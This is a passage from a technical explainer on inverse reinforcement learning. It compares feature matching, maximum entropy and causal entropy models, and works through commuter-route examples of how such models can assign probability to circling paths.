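The nice driver's counts are fairly close, but the nasty driver's are not, because it spends 32% of the time in the middle lane instead of 47%. Anyone watching would still recognise the style. Each driver is a single policy that a person chose from the set, and only the mixture of policies is guaranteed to match.

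Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, independently tested how closely the policy learned by the max-margin method resembled the expert's. They used 10 by 10 grids, five features and ten demonstrations. They measured error as the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visited. The max-margin method had an average error of 0.047, which rose to 0.247 when they added random noise to the features. Among their own methods, the one that did best on the noisy features had an error of 0.005 without noise and 0.016 with it. They also found the projection method less reliable than max-margin, whereas Abbeel and Ng had found it slightly faster to converge.

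A defender of the any-match view can fairly reply that nobody promised resemblance. But Neu and Szepesvári also object to the reward guarantee itself, because it depends on the units of the features. A tolerance of 0.5 allows an error of half a mile if the learner records interstate driving in miles, but 50 miles if it uses units of a hundred miles. The larger unit also makes the weight 100 times bigger for a driver with the same preferences, which can violate the assumption that the weights are small. Exact matches don't have this problem, since averages that agree in one unit agree in all of them.

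### When something that matters is missing

The guarantee covers only rewards that the recorded features can express. If the three-route driver's reward is −1 for every mile, her total is −10 a trip and the circling mixture's is −12.8, even though the mixture exactly matches her interstate miles and bridges.

The driver and the mixture both average 5 interstate miles, so the mixture's extra distance must come from other roads, not directly from the circling. It averages 7.8 miles on those roads, compared with the driver's 5, because it takes the local streets much more often.

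Haug and colleagues bound this kind of loss. Scale the driver's full list of weights, including those on unrecorded features, so that its length is 1. The "teaching risk" is the length of the part that the learner can't see. If the learner matches the recorded features exactly, then

reward gap ≤ teaching risk × distance between the full feature expectations

Suppose her weights are −0.8 on interstate miles and −0.6 on total miles. The teaching risk is 0.6 and the full feature expectations differ by 2.8 miles, so the loss is at most 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68. The mixture's loss equals this bound. If she cared only about interstate miles, the risk would be zero. But calculating the risk requires knowing what the learner has missed.

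A stricter kind of matching sometimes helps. Gammelli and colleagues' textbook definition requires feature expectations to match from every starting state, while Abbeel and Ng average over starting states. The stricter version would rule out the mirror-image agent in Haug and colleagues' row of five cells, because an expert that starts at the far left passes through the middle cell on its way to the right, while the mirror-image agent stays to the left of that cell. For a driver who always starts from home, though, the two versions are the same.

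Another option is to let the learner find its own features, which Jain and colleagues do by training a neural network. On ten simulated movement tasks, given one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, their method scored 16% higher on average than competing methods. They concede that there is generally no way to ensure that the learned features contain whatever the expert's reward depends on.

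Matching can also go wrong if the learner can't match the human. Arbital gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't work out how. Collecting stars then becomes the clearest sign that the human is playing, so the weights favour stars. The learner may spend its time chasing them and score very few points, when it might have scored as well as the human by ignoring them.

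### When the reward isn't a sum

Recording the right quantity isn't always enough. Suppose the driver has to reach the office within 35 minutes and always takes a 30-minute route. A model that takes 20 minutes on half its trips and 40 on the other half has the same average travel time, but it's late half the time. Lateness depends on how long each trip takes, which the average doesn't show.

The designer can fix this by adding a feature that counts late arrivals, which makes the reward a weighted sum again. Each state then has to include the time since departure as well as the road segment, which makes the decision process much larger. The designer also has to know about the deadline. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every state and action, any reward on states and actions becomes linear. For Pittsburgh, that would mean about 900,000 features instead of 22, and it still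 wouldn't cover the deadline unless the states included time. Abbeel and Ng left rewards that are non-linear in the features as an open problem. Linearity is still a common assumption. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) calls a closely related form of it standard and says that it underlies feature matching.

### Abbeel and Ng's replies

Abbeel and Ng recognized that the features might be incomplete and showed that performance then degrades gradually. Suppose the true reward in each state differs from the weighted sum by at most η. Over a discounted trip, these errors add up to at most η/(1 − γ). The weighted sum may overstate the learner's total by that much and understate the expert's by the same amount, so a learner that matches the expert's feature counts exactly falls short of the expert by at most 2η/(1 − γ).

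With their discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 200 times η, so the error in each state has to be very small for the bound to be reassuring. Shorter trips give a better result. If the three-route driver minds every mile, a weight of −1 on interstate miles leaves out the part of her reward that comes from miles on other roads, which are 8 on A, 2 on B and 4 on C. Any mixture averages between 2 and 8 of these miles, so no match can lower her reward by more than 6, and the circling mixture lowers it by 2.8. But a designer can only do this calculation after noticing that other miles matter, and by then it would be easier to record them.

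Their other reply is to have the designer choose a policy. When the algorithm stops, at least one of the policies it has produced does as well as the expert, to within the tolerance, whatever the true weights are. By Carathéodory's theorem again, the designer never has to inspect more than k + 1 of these policies. For Pittsburgh, that would be a manageable 23.

Starting from A in the three-route example, the designer would see two policies: always take the local streets, and always circle. If the driver dislikes the interstate and bridges, the local-streets policy earns more reward than she does, and if she likes them, the circling policy does. An exact match can never earn more than she does, as Arbital notes. The designer would presumably choose the local streets, because people don't drive in circles to get to work.

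This is a sensible selection principle, but it depends on the designer's knowledge of driving, which isn't in the feature counts. It also can't recover what the driver does, since neither policy ever takes route B.

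## The view that the least committed match should be chosen

A designer can choose between "always take the local streets" and "always circle" because she knows how people drive. The maximum entropy principle can be applied without that knowledge. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, it selects the one that spreads probability most evenly over the paths.

### Entropy

If a model gives a path probability P, then −log P measures how surprising that path would be. It is 0 for a path that is certain, and it grows as the path gets rarer. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise:

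H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

Paths with zero probability add nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The "always A" model has an entropy of 0. A model that takes each of the three routes a third of the time has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.099 nats, the maximum for three routes.

The circling mixture has an entropy of −0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199 nats. The driver's own split, half A and half B, has log 2 = 0.693 nats. Both match her averages of 5 interstate miles and 0.5 bridges, but another match has a higher entropy than either:

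| A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| 59.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 0.724 |
| 77% | 20% | 3% | 0.628 |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.199 |

Entropy rises steeply when a path goes from no probability to a little, so the most even match gives C some probability. Once C's probability passes about 1%, the entropy lost by taking trips from B outweighs the gain.

### The argument for maximum entropy

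The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the principle in 1957. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes how he connected the entropy of thermodynamics with the entropy Claude Shannon had defined for information, and reinterpreted statistical mechanics as a kind of inference. A physicist who knows only the average energy of a gas still has to assign probabilities to its possible states. Jaynes advised using the available information and assuming nothing more.

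A learner with only average feature counts is in a similar position. Ziebart and colleagues argue that an arbitrary match may favour some paths over others in ways that the features don't imply. Routes A and A2, for example, are both local-street routes with the same counts, so maximum entropy makes them equally likely. For the driver who always takes a shortest route across the street grid, it makes all 184,756 shortest routes equally likely.

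The argument is less compelling for A, B and C, whose counts differ. Many people would find it stranger to predict circling on 1% of trips than to rule it out. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues argue that if we care only about matching feature counts, it isn't sensible to choose a distribution that shows preferences about anything else. But a designer may care about something else and have failed to record it.

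### Deriving the distribution

We want the distribution with the highest entropy whose feature expectations equal f̃ and whose probabilities add up to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number. Write θ for the multipliers on the features and μ for the multiplier on total probability:

L = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + μ (Σ P(ζ) − 1)

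At the maximum, a tiny change in any one path's probability leaves L unchanged. The derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is therefore zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(θ · f(ζ)) times exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ))

Z is the partition function, a sum over all paths. The exponent θ · f(ζ) has the same form as the linear reward, so the multipliers are the reward weights. A path's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

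Only one match has the highest entropy. If two different matches tied, their average would also match the feature counts and would have higher entropy than either.

In the three-route example, let x be the ratio of B's probability to A's. C has ten times B's feature counts, so its probability is x¹⁰ times A's. Matching 5 interstate miles requires

(10x + 100x¹⁰) / (1 + x + x¹⁰) = 5

The solution is x ≈ 0.667, which gives 59.4% A, 39.6% B and 1.0% C.

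This isn't how the driver behaves, since she splits her trips evenly between A and B. The two commuters from the first section are a clearer case. For averages of 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridges, maximum entropy gives the third commuter's distribution:

| Route | First commuter | Second commuter | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate, then bridge | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| Interstate, then shore road | 20% | 40% | 32% |
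| Streets, then bridge | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Streets, then shore road | 60% | 40% | 48% |

The reward is the sum of one part for the interstate and one for the bridge, so its exponential is a product of two factors. The choice at the lake therefore doesn't depend on the road before it. Both commuters have a definite habit at the lake, in opposite directions, but the model's distribution reflects neither habit. This is a reasonable compromise when only the averages are known, but it predicts neither commuter well.

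The exponential form also gives "no further preference" a precise meaning. The probability of a particular series of trips depends only on the number of trips and their total feature counts. Ten trips on B have the same totals as nine on A followed by one on C, so the model gives each series the same probability, about 1 in 10,500.

### What the weights mean

Doubling all the weights doesn't affect a driver who always takes her best route, but in the exponential model it makes high-reward routes more likely relative to the others. B is 0.667 times as likely as A, and with doubled weights it would be 0.445 times as likely. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the driver takes high-reward routes, as well as what she prefers.

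Maximum entropy selects a unique path distribution, but it doesn't guarantee unique reward weights. In the three-route example, bridges always come with ten interstate miles, so the data determine only the combined weight of ten miles and a bridge, which is −0.405. The weights could be about −0.04 per interstate mile and 0 per bridge, or about 0.06 per interstate mile and −1 per bridge. The first pair implies that the driver dislikes the interstate and the second that the driver likes it, yet both give the same path probabilities.

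The weights must also be finite, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. If the driver averages 0 interstate miles, only "always A" matches, and no finite weights produce it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore assume that the averages are achievable and that every action has nonzero probability. They add that allowing a small tolerance in the match removes the problem.

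### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Another way to get the same model is to assume the exponential form from the start and look for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log probability of the trips is

θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is the model's own list of feature expectations. The gradient, the direction in which the log probability rises fastest, is therefore

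f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed counts minus expected counts. When the gradient is zero, the model matches the demonstrations.

In the three-route example, a learner could start with both weights at zero. Each route then has a probability of one third, and the model averages 36.7 interstate miles and 3.67 bridges. The driver averages 5 and 0.5, so the gradient is about −31.7 for miles and −3.17 for bridges, and the learner lowers both weights. It repeats this in small steps until the model's averages match the driver's. The average log probability is concave in the weights, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

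Most implementations use the likelihood version. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that this version also works when the reward is a non-linear function, such as a neural network. The argument from entropy and feature matching no longer applies to such rewards, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

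Feature averages computed from demonstrations are estimates, so matching them exactly can fit noise. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire showing that allowing for this uncertainty is equivalent to penalizing the absolute size of the weights, with larger penalties for features whose averages are noisier. The error bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, which makes it practical to use many features.

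Likelihood can also separate drivers whose trips are mixed together. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* fits several sets of weights at once, one for each type of expert. It alternates between estimating the probability that each path came from each type and updating each type's weights with the gradient above, counting each path in proportion to that probability. In a small test on a grid, the input was twenty unlabeled paths, ten from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks.

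### Computing the counts without listing paths

Each gradient step requires the model's expected counts, but a city has too many paths to list. We can instead compute the counts by working backward from the destination and then forward from the start. The commuter's four routes illustrate the method.

Her weights in the maximum entropy model are −0.0405 per interstate mile and −1.386 per bridge. When exponentiated, these weights multiply a path's score by 2/3 for every ten miles of interstate and by 1/4 for each bridge. The streets and the shore road leave the score unchanged.

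The backward pass gives each state the total score of all paths from there to the destination:

1. The office gets 1.
2. At the lake, the bridge contributes 1/4 and the shore road 1, so the total is 5/4, whichever road she arrived by.
3. At home, the interstate contributes 2/3 × 5/4 = 5/6 and the streets 5/4, so the total is 25/12. This is Z.

Each action's probability is its share of the total. She takes the interstate with probability (5/6) / (25/12) = 0.4 and the bridge with probability (1/4) / (5/4) = 0.2.

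The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at home and divides it according to these shares. A probability of 0.4 goes along the interstate and 0.6 along the streets, then 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.2 goes across the bridge. The model therefore averages 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridge crossings, which match the demonstrations, so the gradient is zero.

For trips of up to 20 transitions in Pittsburgh, each pass involves at most 20 × 900,000 = 18 million updates, compared with the earlier estimate of 3.5 billion sequences from a single starting point. Doubling the length to 40 transitions doubles the updates to 36 million but raises the number of sequences to about 12 billion billion.

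Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms only approximate the model's visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most online implementations had copied the approximation. Snoswell and colleagues' exact version tracks paths of each length separately, and it recovered rewards better in their experiments.

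### Whole paths instead of single turns

The principle could also apply to each turn separately. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one that comes close to this. At each junction, the earlier model gives every action a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that follows that action.

Their example has three equally good paths between two points. Path 3 separates from the others at the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a road and split later. In the turn-by-turn model, the two options at the first junction are equally good, so path 3 gets 50% of the trips and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each path a third. Its backward pass scores the shared road 2, because two paths lie beyond it, and path 3 scores 1, so the shared road gets two thirds of the trips.

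In the turn-by-turn model, a path loses probability each time it passes another attractive turning, even if no other path has a higher reward. The route with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable. Researchers who label sequences of words call this problem label bias. Ziebart and colleagues note that the probabilities in their example would differ for the return trip.

A driver who tosses a coin at each junction would take path 3 half the time, so neither model is correct for every driver. But if the aim is to learn preferences between routes, a model that gives equally good routes equal probability is easier to interpret. It also predicted taxi routes slightly better.

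### When chance affects the outcome

So far, each action has had only one possible result. Suppose instead that an agent can take a long, safe road to its goal or a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and ends in disaster the other half. Gleave and Toyer give this example, simplified from one in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −100 for the disaster.

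The 2008 paper extends the path model to such cases by multiplying the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of its chance outcomes. Without discounting, the scores are:

| Path | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road, goal | 1 × e¹ = 2.72 | 67% |
| Shortcut, goal | 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36 | 33% |
| Shortcut, disaster | 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0 | 0% |

According to this model, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and always gets through safely. No policy can achieve that, because half of all shortcuts end in disaster. Gleave and Toyer show that with heavy enough discounting, the model even predicts that the agent prefers the shortcut, although the safe road has a much higher expected reward.

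Maximising plain path entropy causes a related problem. Path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in the agent's choices and the uncertainty in what happens next, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results just because they are unpredictable.

Ziebart and colleagues solved this in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the choices:

H(A‖S) = average of Σ −log P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

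The entropy is called causal because each action's probability depends only on the states and actions up to that moment. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the whole sequence of states, as if a driver choosing the shortcut already knew whether it would work.

When the features add up over steps and the next state depends only on the current state and action, maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching gives

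Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

and the probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The first sum runs over possible next states and the second over actions. Replacing the log of summed exponentials with a maximum gives the standard method for finding optimal behaviour, which is why people call this one "soft value iteration".

The first equation averages V over the possible outcomes, whereas the older model takes the log of the average of exp V. For the shortcut, averaging gives (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −100) = −49.5, so under causal entropy the probability of taking it is less than one in a billion billion. The older model gives log(0.5e¹ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.31, only slightly below the safe road's 1. If each action has only one possible outcome, as on the road network, the two calculations agree.

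Snoswell and colleagues derived the older model another way, as the matching distribution closest to the environment's own dynamics, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/q). Minimising this divergence can change the probabilities of chance events as well as the agent's choices, so the model can treat lucky outcomes as more likely than they are. If we allow only distributions that some policy can produce, the probabilities of chance events cancel out of the divergence, and minimising it is the same as maximising causal entropy.

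Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They generated five noisy attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long, and compared their method with maximum margin planning. No weights made the noisy flights optimal, and the controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly under the true cost. The causal entropy model learned weights whose optimal controller outperformed the demonstrations. The true cost was quadratic and the learner matched quadratic features, so the features left out nothing relevant. The experiment therefore supports the method's handling of noisy demonstrators, but doesn't test it with incomplete features.

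### Protection against the worst prediction

Philosophers and statisticians have disputed the argument from neutrality for decades. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop a different justification, which Flemming Topsøe had published for ordinary entropy in 1979. It treats prediction as a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for every path, and an opponent then chooses the true distribution from those that match the feature counts. The forecaster's loss on each trip is −log of the probability she gave to the path taken.

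The maximum entropy forecast minimises the worst average loss the opponent can inflict. In the exponential model, the loss on a path is log Z − θ · f(ζ). Its average depends on the true distribution only through the feature expectations, which are the same for every distribution the opponent can choose. The maximum entropy forecaster therefore always loses the same amount on average, which equals the entropy of her forecast, 0.724 nats in the three-route example. If a forecaster uses any other forecast, the opponent can choose the maximum entropy distribution as the truth. Average log loss is lowest only when the forecast equals the truth, so that forecaster loses more than 0.724 nats.

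| Forecast for A, B and C | Loss if the truth is 50%, 50%, 0% | Loss if the truth is 95%, 0%, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.693 | infinite |
| 59.4%, 39.6%, 1.0% | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| 77%, 20%, 3% | 0.935 | 0.424 |
| 95%, 0%, 5% | infinite | 0.199 |

The driver's own distribution is the best forecast if she drives that way, but a single circling trip would make its loss infinite. The maximum entropy forecast's loss is only 0.031 nats per trip higher if she does drive that way, and it protects against every other possibility the averages allow.

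This justification assumes that the true distribution matches the averages the learner uses, so errors in those averages weaken the guarantee. The general theorem also requires the set of possible true distributions to be closed and convex, as it is here. For the causal version, Ziebart and colleagues also require that the forecaster knows the probability of every chance event and predicts each action using only what has already happened.

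The argument also doesn't establish that a forecaster should prepare for the worst, since a commuter doesn't choose her routes to make forecasts fail. Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise the principle. They note that worst-case methods have problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The guarantee also depends on log loss, which gives an infinite penalty when something the forecaster called impossible happens. Log loss suits data compression and some kinds of betting, but for a navigation app, how often it predicts the wrong turn might matter more.

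### Other measures of commitment

Grünwald and Dawid show that other losses have their own versions of entropy, with similar worst-case guarantees under suitable conditions. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, use one based on squared error. For a single choice, their version of Tsallis entropy is

½ (1 − Σ P²)

and maximising it minimises the worst-case Brier score, half the sum of squared differences between the forecast and what happened. The Brier score is never more than 1, even if the forecaster called the event impossible.

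Probabilities under Tsallis entropy are linear in reward, except that any action whose value falls below a threshold gets a probability of exactly zero. Lee and colleagues object to the exponential form because, when there are many actions, the small probabilities it gives to actions the expert never takes add up to a large total.

If we treat the three routes as a single choice, the Tsallis solution is 52.5% A, 47.3% B and 0.3% C. This is closer to the driver's behavior than the ordinary solution, but it still includes some circling. C drops to exactly zero only if she averages less than about 4.7 interstate miles. So a method that can rule out a path won't necessarily rule out one the driver never takes.

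In simulations, Lee and colleagues' method learned several distinct ways of doing a task without losing performance, and it earned more reward than existing methods on four control problems. Their policies also used a different kind of neural network, so the choice of entropy may not account for all of the improvement.

Another approach keeps the logarithm but measures evenness relative to a reference distribution q. The learner minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q instead of maximising entropy, and the solution becomes

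P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where Z now includes q as well. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their reference from a baseline policy combined with the environment's dynamics. Their learner can estimate the gradient from sampled paths, reweighted to represent the model, so it doesn't need a planner to solve the decision process again for each set of weights. They report good policies from few demonstrations in simulated car racing, a grid world and a ball-in-a-cup game.

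The reference can make a large difference. Suppose the designer gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1% before seeing any averages. The solution that matches the driver's counts is then 52.9% A, 46.8% B and 0.3% C, whereas ordinary maximum entropy gives C 1.0%.

Snoswell and colleagues show that ordinary maximum entropy is the special case with no baseline policy, where the reference distribution depends only on the dynamics. On a road network, this reference gives every path equal weight. A baseline driver who turns at random gives the same reference if all paths have the same number of steps and every junction has the same number of exits. Otherwise the two differ, because a random driver is less likely to complete a particular long route than a particular short one.

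### Does the answer depend on the map?

Equal weight for every path sounds neutral, but it depends on what the map counts as a path. Suppose a mapmaker records the two lanes of a street on route A as separate roads. A is now two paths with identical feature counts. Maximum entropy gives equal probability to each, and the totals change even though the driver and her averages are the same:

| Map | A | B | C |
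|---|---|---|---|
| Three paths | 59.4% | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| A recorded as two paths | 70.8% | 26.9% | 2.3% |
| B recorded as two paths | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.04% |

Recording B as two paths happens to bring the model very close to the driver's real behaviour, and recording A as two takes it further away. So the objection that "least committed" depends on how the paths are described is correct. The worst-case argument doesn't avoid this objection, because predicting the lane as well as the route is a different problem for the forecaster.

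A reference distribution is the best available answer. If the two copies of A share the weight A had before, maximum entropy relative to that reference gives 59.4%, 39.6% and 1.0% on all of these maps. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give each route, but the decision is now explicit and others can question it.

A real road network gives some basis for deciding which paths to count as separate. Two parallel streets are different options for a driver, while two lanes of the same street usually aren't, and a neighbourhood with more ways through it may well attract more trips. Some changes to the map are also harmless. Splitting a road into shorter segments end to end creates no new paths, so it doesn't affect the solution unless the model limits the number of segments in a trip.

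The map also matters less when the features rule out more path distributions. If the learner recorded total miles as well, only the driver's own split between A and B would match, and maximum entropy would give the same totals on all three maps.

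## Whether maximum entropy stops the planner from circling

Maximum entropy makes circling rarer but doesn't rule it out. In the three-route example, it cuts route C's share of trips from as much as 5% to about 1%. But each trip on route C covers 100 interstate miles, so these trips account for about a fifth of the model's interstate driving.

That example has only one circling path. Suppose the driver could leave the loop after any number of laps, with route B counting as one lap. Each extra lap multiplies a path's probability by the same factor, which must be 1/3 to match 5 interstate miles. The model assigns 67% of trips to A, 22% to B, and the other 11% to paths with more than one lap. Those paths account for 56% of its interstate miles. The driver's averages haven't changed, but the map now contains more circling paths, and maximum entropy gives each of them some probability.

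### Less likely but more numerous

Each extra loop lowers a path's reward, which makes that path less likely. But allowing extra loops also creates more paths. Imagine a junction with one exit to the destination and three loops that lead back to the junction, each costing c. One path has no loops, three paths have one loop, nine have two, and 3ⁿ have n. The exit costs the same on every path, so we can ignore it and give each path with n loops a weight of exp(−cn). The total weight is

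1 + 3e⁻ᶜ + 9e⁻²ᶜ + … = Σ (3e⁻ᶜ)ⁿ

This sum is finite only if 3e⁻ᶜ is below 1, which means that c has to exceed log 3, or about 1.10.

| Cost of a loop | 3e⁻ᶜ | Trips with no loops | Average loops per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.104 | no distribution exists | no distribution exists |
| 1.1 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 720 |
| 1.5 | 0.669 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 59% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.2 |

If each loop has a cost of 1, a path with one loop has 0.37 times the weight of the direct path. There are three such paths, so together they outweigh the direct one. The nine paths with two loops together outweigh those three, and so on for each additional loop. The total weight is therefore infinite, even though every loop has a positive cost.

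At a cost of 1.5, the model averages two loops a trip, yet the direct path is still the most likely single path. Google Maps returns the route with the highest reward rather than a random draw from the model, so loops in the distribution needn't appear in its directions. Loops do affect predictions of how many drivers will use a street, and they affect training because the gradient compares the driver's counts with the model's averages over all paths.

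Limiting the number of loops makes the sum finite for every cost, but the limit can then determine the average number of loops. At a cost of 1, the model averages about 13 loops if the limit is 20, and about 90 if the limit is 100.

### The eigenvalue condition

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives the general condition for a road network. The condition uses a matrix with one row and one column for each road segment except the destination. Each entry is the exponential of the reward for moving from one segment to another, or zero if drivers can't make that move. The nth power of this matrix gives the total weight of all n-step paths between each pair of segments. For large n, these totals grow or shrink by a roughly constant factor per step, which is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. For the three-loop junction, the matrix is the single number 3e⁻ᶜ.

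By the theorem, the training loss (the average log loss on the recorded trips) is finite if the eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The paper's main text describes the failure as the eigenvalue dropping below 1, but the proof shows that the failure comes from it rising above 1. Ziebart had briefly noted the condition in his 2010 thesis, and the Google team found that mention after preparing their paper.

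The proof follows the backward pass, which repeatedly multiplies the weights by the matrix. The full matrix includes the destination, where the only move is to stay put for zero reward, and this contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If the largest eigenvalue for the rest of the network is below 1, the weights converge, every trip has some chance of ending, and the expected number of visits to each segment is finite. If it is above 1, the weight of continuing to drive outgrows the weight of arriving. In the limit the policy never enters the destination, so any trip that did arrive has a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. The proof doesn't cover the case where the eigenvalue for the rest of the network is exactly 1, though the Google team suspect that the loss is infinite there too. It is infinite at the three-loop junction, because the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on.

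One quick check is to add up the weights of the moves out of each segment. If every total is below 1, so is the eigenvalue. With three moves of equal reward out of every segment, each move needs a reward below −1.10. If all rewards are zero, every move has a weight of 1, and the eigenvalue exceeds 1 in any ordinary street network. A learner therefore can't start with all its reward weights at zero in a real city, though it can in the three-route example.

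The Google team ran into this problem during training. When rewards came close to zero, the backward pass had trouble converging and the loss spiked. They also proved that each step multiplies the error by roughly the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, which helps explain the slow convergence. At the three-loop junction, halving the error takes about 500 steps if a loop costs 1.1, but fewer than two if it costs 1.5.

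They managed the problem by carefully choosing starting weights, learning rates and stopping conditions. They also proved that when rewards are linear, the weight vectors with finite loss form a convex set, so the average of any two weight vectors in the set also has finite loss, but a large training step can still land outside the set. Their own method avoids the problem by considering every path for a fixed number of steps and then assuming that the driver follows the best route from there.

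### What finite trips guarantee

Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that the sum over paths can be infinite even when every reward is negative. They added that if the demonstrated trips all end after finitely many steps, the fitted weights must give a finite sum. An infinite sum would give every recorded trip a probability of zero, so any weights that give those trips some probability fit better.

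This is true of the final fit, but the search for it can still fail. Transport researchers have studied this closely because they use the same model, which they call "recursive logit". Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström introduced it in 2013. In their version, a traveller at each junction adds a random error to the value of each turn and takes the best. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities come from the same recursion as soft value iteration. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) sets out the equivalence and its conditions, which include ruling out "infinitely attractive cycles".

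*Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) simulated trips on a small benchmark network based on Sioux Falls. The true weights gave a finite sum, and none of the simulated trips contained a loop. But the search failed on all ten samples because it stepped to weights that made the sum infinite. With the data pooled, the search reached the true weights from only one of three starting points.

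The guarantee also allows a lot of circling, since an average of 720 loops per trip is still finite. Matching the driver's counts limits the loops in a fitted model. For instance, if the learner records total miles, the model's trips have the same average length as the driver's. But if that average is 10 miles, up to 10% of the model's trips could still be 100 miles or longer.

Ziebart and colleagues also gave every road segment a fixed penalty, which worked out to the equivalent of 1.4 seconds. They included it to discourage paths made of many short roads, but it also increases the total penalty for circling the block.

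### Removing loops by hand

Both driving studies also removed trips with loops from their data. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of their taxi trips for being too short, too cyclic or too noisy, but didn't give a figure for each reason. The Google team removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. Some of the cyclic taxi trips were probably real driving, since a driver looking for passengers may well circle.

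Dropping cyclic trips lowers the feature counts the model has to match. Suppose that at the three-loop junction, five trips in 100 contain one loop and the rest contain none. To match the average of 0.05 loops per trip, the model needs a cost of about 4.1 per loop. Without those five trips, the average is 0, and only a model that never loops can match it.

This works because the loops at that junction have their own feature. The driver in the three-route example never circles, so there are no cyclic trips to drop, and the model still takes C on 1% of trips.

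Ziebart and colleagues applied a second filter to the model. They calculated the probability of each recorded trip within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all paths up to some length. This made training faster and limited the cycles the model included. In the three-route example, a filter like this would exclude C. The only remaining distribution that matches the feature counts is an even split between A and B, which is what the driver does, so entropy plays no part in finding it.

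In a real city, many paths remain after filtering, so maximum entropy is still needed to select a distribution over them. But the 2008 model allowed few loops, so its success at predicting taxi routes is weak evidence that maximum entropy prevents circling.

Excluding paths can also remove some that people use. Dial's 1971 traffic model allowed only "efficient" paths. Akamatsu (1996), in *Cyclic flows, Markov process and stochastic traffic assignment*, objected that Dial's model sometimes put no traffic on paths that many vehicles take, and proposed a version of the exponential model with no restriction on paths.

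Banning only the loops is difficult. *A study on logit assignment which excludes all cyclic flows* (1998) shows that an existing formula meant to do this could still allow some loops, and that the correct formula requires listing the paths. A model that tracks only the current road has no record of the roads already visited. A cap on trip length is easier to enforce because the model only has to add a count of the steps so far.

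Oyama tested such a cap on 410 walks in central Yokohama. For each destination, the cap allowed about a third more steps than the most direct route from the farthest recorded starting point, or more if a recorded walk was longer than that. With the cap, the model gave walks not used to fit it about 1.33 times as much probability on average (a geometric mean) as it did without the cap.

The improvement in fit on the 410 walks implies that the uncapped model put at most 28% of its probability, on average, on paths beyond the cap. This is an upper bound because removing a share q of the probability multiplies the probability of every remaining path by 1/(1 − q), and refitting the weights can only improve the fit further. Some of the paths beyond the cap would have been long detours rather than loops.

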